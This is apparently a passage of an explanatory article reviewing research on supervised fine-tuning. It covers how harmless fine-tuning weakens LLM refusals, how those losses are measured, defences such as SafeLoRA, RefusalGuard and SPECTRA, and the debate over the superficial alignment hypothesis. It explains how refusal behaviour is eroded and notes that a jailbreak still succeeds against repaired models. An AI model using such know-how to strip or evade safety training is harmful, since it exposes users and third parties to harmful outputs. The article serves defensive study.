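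In a third test, they copied the internal state from the untuned model into the tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. That figure is not very informative by itself, because the model computes the next token's probabilities directly from this state, so copying it is almost the same as copying the answer. Copying the state at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative.

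Chhabra and colleagues, by contrast, compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with its medical version at layer 13 of 32 and concluded that the cause lay in earlier layers. Layer 13's attention and feed-forward parts added about a quarter less of the refusal signal in the medical model, but almost none of that difference came from the layer's own weights. The two studies used different models, data and measurements, so both may be right about their own cases, but together they don't support the claim that the damage is always in the last layer.

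#### Recognising harm and answering anyway

The routing explanation requires a model's recognition of harm to be at least partly separate from its refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for each in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models. They compared the model's internal state at the last token of the user's request with its state at the last token of the chat template's closing markers, just before the reply.

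At the end of the request, the model's internal state grouped requests by whether they were harmful, so harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests. By the end of the template, the state grouped requests by whether the model would refuse, and those same requests resembled harmless ones that it answered.

To check that the two signals do different things, the researchers took harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Pushing the internal state in the direction associated with harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it in the direction associated with refusal generally left it at "No". If harmfulness and refusal were a single signal, both pushes would have had the same effect.

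Zhao and colleagues also found that training could remove refusals while hardly changing the harmfulness signal. But they trained on harmful examples, so their result doesn't show that the signal also survives training on ordinary tasks. The closest evidence on harmless data comes from Chhabra and colleagues, who found that harmful and harmless prompts were harder to tell apart at layer 13 after medical training. They measured this at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues locate refusal, so it doesn't show whether the model's ability to recognize harmful prompts changed.

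Even before fine-tuning, models sometimes fail to recognise harmful requests. Among harmful requests that the original models had wrongly answered, the harmfulness signal correctly classified 94% for Llama-2, but only 59% for Llama-3 and 55% for Qwen2. The models may have answered the requests it missed because they failed to recognise the harm.

The three explanations are largely compatible. If fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognizing harm and refusing, the change would appear first in a response's opening tokens. If the model's signal for harm is separate from its signal for refusal, that would explain why making a response start with an apology can restore the refusal. The evidence supports the broad idea that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals more than its recognition of harm. It is much less clear which layers are responsible, or whether the same happens in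 much larger models.

### Can we trust the measurements?

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that some reported losses of safety are really failures to write a sensible answer. They used LoRA to train four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each on five harmless datasets with four combinations of settings. After each of five passes through the data, they tested the models on 1,840 harmful requests.

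One of the datasets, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter. After training on it, Qwen3-4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter too, which is an example of format specialization. A reply of "C" doesn't help anyone do harm, but Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, marked many of these replies as unsafe. It marked 48.7% of all replies from the most accurate version of the tuned model as unsafe, compared with 27.0% before training.

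The parcel company could have the same problem. A model trained on record A might answer a request for a stranger's address with a JSON object whose issue field contains "address request". That reply neither refuses nor reveals anything, and a judge trained on ordinary conversations could classify it as a refusal or as compliance.

#### Answering is not always harmful

A second problem is that researchers define unsafe answers differently. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, and others count only harmful answers. A reply that explains why a plan is dangerous and suggests where to find help is unsafe under the first method but not the second.

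Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both methods to models trained on Alpaca, whose replies are ordinary text. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness. For Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, harmful answers became less common between the first and fifth training passes, while compliance rose overall. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models.

The result can also reverse depending on the test requests. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on one set of requests and more on another.

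#### How much of the effect remains?

Harmful answers usually became more common in the first one or two passes through the training data, then less common again. By the end, only Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers more often on average than before training. Both 8-billion-weight models were close to where they had started, and Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers less often.

The results from Vishnubhotla and colleagues are hard to reconcile with those from Asif and Amiri. Both teams used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Asif and Amiri report that the trained model gave harmful answers to 34% to 39% of requests, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues report 6.9%, up from 5.1% before training. The teams used different test requests and judges, and probably different training settings, any of which could explain some of the gap.

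The objection is weaker against Guo and colleagues' results after 100 examples. Alpaca contains free-form answers, so training on it should not teach a model to reply with single letters, and a slightly stricter judge would not explain an increase from 6% to 75%. Their results for Llama after 5,000 examples are more doubtful, because a model that performs close to chance on MMLU may also write poor answers to harmful requests.

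Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores to detect nonsense. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss that a separate language model gives to a text, so incoherent text usually has high perplexity. They also suggest rewriting safety tests in the format the model was trained on. Either way, the company should test its model on the same requests before and after fine-tuning, since the later score means little without a baseline.

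### What can a developer do about it?

#### Add refusals to the training data

Refusal examples give the loss a reason to prefer "answer unless the request is harmful" over "answer everything".

A model that has lost its refusals may need very few safety examples to regain them. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 10 safety examples brought the share of unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. They take this as further evidence that the model still recognised harm, since 10 examples could hardly teach it to do so from scratch.

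Adding refusals to the training data will probably cause more false refusals, especially if the added refusals share a fixed opening or the data lacks matching harmless requests. Guo and colleagues checked for side effects with tests of knowledge, reading and science, but these don't measure whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming. Most scores for Llama changed little or improved, but one version's score fell 10.6 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

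#### Use a different prompt after training

Refusals depend partly on the chat template. When Zhao and colleagues removed the closing markers after the user's request, Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, and Qwen2's fell from 98% to 81%.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, used this sensitivity as a defence. They fine-tuned models without a safety prompt, a standing instruction to avoid harmful answers, and added it only when they used the tuned model. They found that this reduced the increase in unsafe behaviour after training on maths problems, medical conversations and general instructions. A plausible reason is that the model learns the habit of always answering under one prompt, and the habit carries over less strongly to another.

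The same weakening could affect the skill the company wants. Adding a safety prompt only after fine-tuning goes against OpenAI's advice to put the best prompt in every training example, and a company that does this should check that its JSON records and apologies are still as good.

#### Restrict what training can change

LoRA is the simplest restriction, and it worked well for Guo and colleagues when the dataset was small. SafeLoRA, a method from 2024, restricts the updates further. It compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training and uses the difference as a guide to which changes are safe. After ordinary LoRA training, it adjusts any update that departs too far from that guide.

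Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the two methods. For each, the table shows the version with the highest task accuracy.

| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: unsafe answers | SafeLoRA: accuracy | SafeLoRA: unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
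| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

SafeLoRA made both models safer after maths training, but after science training it made them less accurate and, in the versions a developer would probably choose, less safe.

RefusalGuard protects the model's representations instead of its weights. Asif and Amiri first identify a small set of directions in the original model's internal state that are associated with refusing. They then freeze the model and train small modules that edit the internal state as the model reads a prompt. The loss includes a penalty for edits along the refusal directions:

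$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|P\delta\|^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the edit, $P$ keeps only the part of the edit along the refusal directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If an edit moves the state 3 units along those directions and 4 units at right angles to them, the penalty is $9\lambda$ because only the 3 units count. The model can still learn its task through the other directions.

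The table shows results after harmless training. The ranges cover three sets of harmful requests.

| Model and training data | LoRA: unsafe answers | RefusalGuard: unsafe answers | LoRA: task accuracy | RefusalGuard: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, maths | 39–46% | 5–7% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 34–39% | 4–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 33–38% | 4–5% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
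| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 35–40% | 5–6% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

The method lowered task accuracy by 1.7 to 3.7 points. These comparisons don't include the original models or measure false refusals, so a model that had simply become more cautious could also have done well. The method also needs access to the model's internal states during training, which commercial fine-tuning services don't normally offer.

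#### Repair the model afterwards

Chhabra and colleagues' method, SPECTRA, adds the refusal signal back without further training. It needs the weights of both the original and tuned models.

1. It finds a refusal direction $r$ in the original model by subtracting the average internal state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.
2. It runs harmful prompts through the tuned model and finds the few directions in which one layer's output varies most.
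3. It changes that layer's weights so that its output $h$ becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the part of $h$ that lies in the directions from step 2, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A harmful prompt should produce a large value in the brackets and a strong push towards refusal, while a harmless one should produce a value near zero.

The finance version of Gemma, the weakest of the five models, improved most. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 21% to 0% on plain requests and from 72% to 7% on finance questions. For the finance version of Llama-2, the rate on finance questions hardly changed, from 8.5% to 7.1%. One kind of automated jailbreak still succeeded more than 40% of the time against both the law and finance versions of Llama-2.

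False refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, but Chhabra and colleagues measured them on ordinary Alpaca requests. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would have been a harder test. The finance version of Gemma also lost 5 points on BoolQ. Every model needed its own settings for the strength of the change and the number of directions, so a developer would have to repeat the tuning and safety tests for each new version.

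## Does fine-tuning change only the surface of a model's answers?

Format errors disappear early in training, refusals depend heavily on their opening words, and 100 examples can change a model's tone. These findings fit the idea that SFT changes how a model answers more than what it can do. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version of this idea called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, meaning its later training as an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with people.

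Discussions of the hypothesis often run three claims together.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Few examples suffice | Answers keep improving as the training set grows |
| Few tokens change | The tuned and base models disagree throughout an answer |
| No ability is gained | The tuned model solves problems that the base model can't solve under any prompt |

Any of these can be true without the others. A few records could teach the parcel company's model that damage claims expire after 30 days, which would be new knowledge from very little data. In record A, changing only the token "high" to "low" would make the answer wrong.

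### What did LIMA test?

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reasoned that if later training mainly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough. They assembled 1,000 examples: 400 from the question site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short stories, 50 from an existing set of language tasks, and 200 they wrote themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. They then tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights using SFT alone.

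Crowd workers compared the LIMA model's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models, choosing the better answer or saying that neither was significantly better.

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | LIMA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

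The researchers also graded 50 of the answers themselves. They rated half excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked. Of 20 answers to prompts unlike anything in the training data, nine were excellent and four failed.

The training examples contained only about 750,000 tokens, far too little text to teach a model about parenting, recipes and alternate history, so the knowledge in its answers must have come mostly from pretraining. A follow-up experiment supported this conclusion. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45.2% to 76.1% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. In tests with a smaller LLaMA model, training on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement, while filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

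This is good evidence that few examples are needed to produce chat answers that people like, but weaker evidence that SFT adds no ability. Even if 1,000 examples only brought out what the model could already do, a larger or more specialised set might teach it something new.

### Was the evaluation too thin?

The forum post *MetaAI* argues that LIMA's evidence could not support such a broad hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues measured preferences but ran no standard tests of knowledge, coding or truthfulness. Their headline result was that LIMA equalled or beat GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons, but that figure includes the 25% of comparisons in which neither answer was significantly better. The post estimates that LIMA would win 29% of the time if ties were removed.

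One commenter replied that human judgement is often more reliable than benchmarks, because benchmark questions may have leaked into training data. The same commenter added that GPT-4 was an unusually strong model to be compared with. Another noted that training a model as an assistant rarely changes its score on knowledge tests such as MMLU.

Of the models compared with LIMA, only Alpaca 65B started from the same base model, so the other comparisons reflect differences in pretraining as well as tuning. Alpaca's tuning data had 52 times as many examples as LIMA's, but they were of lower quality, so LIMA's win over Alpaca doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

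The post also criticises the safety test. LIMA's training data included only 13 examples that partly or fully declined a request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. However, Zhou and colleagues didn't test the rival models on those prompts.

A later test by Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), reported in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, gave a less favourable result. Fine-tuning the base model Llama-2-7B on the LIMA examples raised its average harmfulness score on AdvBench from 3.84 to 4.63, while Meta's own chat version scored 1.00. The LIMA examples evidently taught the model to answer but not when to refuse. The number of examples may not have been the problem, since a prompt by Lin and colleagues with only a few sample answers lowered the base model's score to 1.29.

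### Which errors stop after 100 examples?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced preferences with tests that mostly have right and wrong answers. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps. In each case, the score $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

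$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6. This growth has to end somewhere, because no score can pass 100%, but the curves don't show the early plateau that Zhou and colleagues found for chat.

To see what was improving, the researchers used GPT-4o to sort the mistakes of two Llama-3 models by type. The training examples taught a fixed format in which the model splits the problem into smaller questions, answers each one, then gives the final answer after a marker. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling with 1,000 examples and with the full training sets.

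The researchers also compared Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on 1,000 LIMA examples with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They used GPT-4o to choose the better answer, following the instructions from the LIMA study.

| Measure | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, maths | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Preferred by GPT-4o, maths | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Correct answers, multi-step questions | 21% | 36% |
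| Preferred by GPT-4o, multi-step questions | 20% | 57% |

In maths, the judge nearly always preferred the model that was usually wrong, probably because that model's answers came with chatbot-style explanations. Human judges might have noticed more of the errors, but the result still supports the complaint that preferences alone can't show what a model is able to do.

These experiments are evidence against the claim that few examples suffice, at least for mathematics. They don't show whether SFT adds ability, because a model with better scores may have either improved its reasoning or learned to apply reasoning it already had, as Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge.

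### How much can the output layer explain?

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the superficial part of a chat model's training directly. They defined that part as whatever a base model can gain by changing how it chooses tokens but not how it processes the text.

A model's layers convert the text so far, $x_t$, into a vector $f(x_t)$. The output layer, a single matrix $W$, turns that vector into one logit per token. The researchers froze everything else in the base model and trained a correction $\Delta W$ to make its next-token probabilities match those of the chat version:

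$$\min_{\Delta W} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_t^{\text{chat}} \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}\big((W+\Delta W)\,f(x_t)\big)\right)$$

KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The last column below shows how much of the chat model's improvement the new output layer reproduced.

| Llama-2 model and test | Base | New output layer | Chat version | Share of gain |
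|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 13B, toxicity score | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 7B, harmfulness score | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 13B, harmfulness score | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 7B, truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% | 94% |
| 13B, truthful and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% | 67% |
| 7B, maths | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
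| 13B, maths | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |

Chen and colleagues report that a new output layer alone accounts for all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of the improvement in maths. The safety result fits the evidence that later training can easily weaken refusals. Attaching the new layer to a model that had lost its safety training restored 88% of the effect of that training.

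The base and chat models differed most in roughly the first 10 tokens of an answer, and the new output layer removed almost all of that difference. Differences later in the answer were harder to remove. These results and Lin and colleagues' count of shifted tokens support the claim that few tokens change.

But one of their examples shows why a count of tokens can mislead. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model ignored the quantities, added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and worked out the cost of each item correctly, but added them incorrectly, writing 204 + 160 + 330 = 894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694.

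The two totals differ by one digit, an 8 instead of a 6, so a very small change in tokens can separate a wrong answer from a right one. The example also shows that the term "superficial" is hard to apply, because the new opening was a change of style but led the model to a better method.

The division into superficial and deep also depends on which layer researchers choose. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, enough to store more than a few stock phrases. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with SFT and found that weight changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with performance gains. This doesn't prove that those changes caused the gains, but we wouldn't expect it if SFT worked mainly through the last layer.

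### How many bits does a task need?

Researchers disagree partly because the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats", so they can test different things and all claim to have tested it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition based on the length of computer programs.

They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on it. If the program can also use a pretrained model, the complexity is

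$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program with access to those weights, with its length measured in bits. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

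A program that can use a language model might need only an instruction and three sample records to turn Dana's email into record A, while a program without one would need rules for much of the English language.

#### Measuring the programs

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers built many and recorded the length and score of each. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and others contained the trained weights of an adapter such as LoRA. Ordinary software libraries didn't count towards the length.

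The researchers used the model itself to compress prompts and examples, so a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.01 takes about 6.6. This number of bits is the SFT loss in different units, so an example to which the model already gives a high probability adds few bits to the program.

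Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program reached 78.4%, and longer programs did little better. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

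#### The reply to the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues had objected that performance levels off only after many examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. Reaching 72% in maths may take very little, while each further point takes much more. Both findings can therefore be true, and the claim that a few examples suffice is incomplete without a target score.

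They also reject the output-layer test. By their measure, training only that layer requires a long program and still gives a poor maths score, while other methods score higher with shorter programs. The pretrained model may therefore already have had the ability behind the part of the maths gain that Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce, even though training the output layer alone couldn't bring it out.

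The new definition makes the hypothesis clearer but also harder to refute. It sets no threshold for what counts as a short program or a high score. Every measured length is only an upper bound, so failing to find a short program doesn't show that none exists. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also couldn't estimate how long the programs would have to be without a pretrained model, which the comparison also requires.

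The researchers conclude that post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining, makes existing abilities much easier to reach, but their results leave open the possibility that it also adds new ones. The best program they found for the pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, scored 58.4% on GSM8K and took up about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. The version that its developers had trained further reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte barely improved its score. Nothing the researchers tried got the extra 24 points from the pretrained version, though the developers' training data included GSM8K's training problems, which could explain part of the difference.

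### Do worked solutions teach reasoning or only its form?

If reasoning comes from pretraining, fine-tuning on flawed solutions should work almost as well as fine-tuning on correct ones, as long as the flawed solutions have the right form. Two studies from 2025 tested this by damaging the solutions in different ways.

#### Ten solutions

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths, on 10 examples at a time. The table gives average scores on five maths tests.

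| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Correct step-by-step solutions | 64.0 |
| Step-by-step solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters in the text | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 |

Ten examples can hardly teach a model mathematics, and wrong answers helped nearly as much as right ones. More data added little. In a related experiment, increasing the number of examples per source from 2 to 10 raised the average from 62.4 to 65.3, and using up to 2,500 did not raise it further. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from imitating a format.

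However, they use "format" to mean the step-by-step solution itself. When a model writes an intermediate result, it can use that result to predict the next tokens, so the steps are part of how it solves the problem, unlike the braces in record A. The model trained on final answers alone also had a format to copy, and it did far worse than the untrained model.

The gain also depended on the model. Here are averages over six tests, with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions for comparison.

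| Base model | Untrained | After 10 examples | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3 | 50.3 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 11.2 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 |

Ten examples closed most of the gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but little of it for Llama and DeepSeek. Yang and colleagues think the Llama and DeepSeek base models are too weak to learn the format from so few examples. Longer training clearly helped these models more, either by teaching them a new skill or by making them use an existing one more reliably.

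The size of the gains is also somewhat uncertain. The paper gives two scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same college maths test, 21.6 and 37.5, so the starting score may depend heavily on how the researchers ran the test.

#### Long solutions with backtracking

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 much longer solutions, in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. This raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, from 16.7% to 56.7%.

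To find out what the model was learning, researchers altered 4,618 correct solutions from another reasoning model. The scores are averages over four maths tests.

| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
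| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5 |
| All steps affected by insertions | 44.5 |

Two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little. The larger differences suggest that how the steps are ordered and connected matters more than whether each one is correct. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content has little effect.

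The score may have held up with 70% random digits and collapsed at 100% because the model could still learn the correct digits at 70%. If the researchers replace each digit with a probability of 70%, choosing the replacement at random from 0 to 9, the original digit appears 37% of the time, because a random choice sometimes matches it. Each of the other nine appears 7% of the time. A model that learns these proportions and picks the most probable digit will still do correct arithmetic. When every digit is random, each has a probability of 10% and the examples contain no arithmetic to learn. The 70% result is therefore weak evidence that content is unimportant.

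In the clearest case of copied style, a model trained on solutions with 67% of their steps deleted picked up the look of careful reasoning. It used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before and wrote answers nine times as long, but its score was 53.5, slightly below the untrained model's.

The "structure" in this study includes checking a result and returning to an earlier step when the check fails, so it is closer to a method than to a surface feature like a heading or a bullet. The study shows that a model can learn this method from thousands of examples, though the researchers found further gains as they increased the data from 4,000 to 64,000 solutions. It doesn't show whether the method was new to the model or one it already had but rarely used.

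Shuffled steps helped in Yang and colleagues' study but not in Li and colleagues', perhaps because the starting models differed. Yang and colleagues began with a base model, which could learn to write out its working even from shuffled solutions. Li and colleagues began with an instruction-tuned model, which probably wrote out its working already and mainly had the longer method left to learn.

### Can SFT add facts or damage them?

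Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could teach Llama-3-8B new knowledge, using 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a follow-up that needed one more step, such as who that artist's father is. They trained the model on the direct questions, together with the facts and answers. The follow-up questions are the better test because the model had not seen them in training.

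| Model | Correct follow-up answers: before | After SFT on the facts | With the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| First trained on multi-step questions | 27% | 55% | 71% |

SFT added usable facts, which contradicts the strictest reading of the hypothesis, though Zhou and colleagues wrote that models learn their knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining, not entirely. The researchers who ran the SFT experiment also say that training on multi-step questions helps a model absorb new knowledge. Their figures support this better for facts given in the prompt, where the gain doubled from 22 to 44 points, than for facts taught by SFT, where it rose from 25 to 28.

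SFT can also make existing knowledge harder to use. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five Llama models to answer short factual questions without reference material. They first sorted the facts by how often the pretrained model completed them correctly. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions.

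Performance peaked at 240 examples for every group of facts the researchers used, and models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse. The researchers trained each model for one pass over its data, so more examples also meant more updates, and either difference could have caused the decline.

The choice of facts also mattered. Here are LLaMA-3-8B's results after fine-tuning on 1,920 examples. The overall score gives equal weight to five groups of test facts, from unknown to well known.

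| Facts in the training data | Overall score | Score on well-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model never completed them correctly | 45.5% | 83.5% |
| Correct in 25–50% of attempts | 57.5% | 90.7% |
| Correct in over 75% of attempts | 53.9% | 93.2% |

Training on unknown facts harmed the model's answers most, even about facts it had reliably gotten right before. A likely reason is that such examples train the model to state things it has no basis for.

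Ye and colleagues then restored the weights that had changed most to their pretrained values. They could undo up to 90% of the updates without lowering performance, and in some cases performance rose by more than 10%. Most of the change to the weights was therefore unnecessary for answering the questions, and some of it was harmful. This fits the view that the useful part of SFT is small, but it also shows that the rest can affect more than style. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more factual errors after training meant to change only their tone.

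It is safer for the parcel company to use SFT to teach the form of an answer and to supply facts that may change, such as the 30-day limit for damage claims, in the prompt. The prompts in the training records should also include these facts, so that the model learns to take the limit from the prompt.
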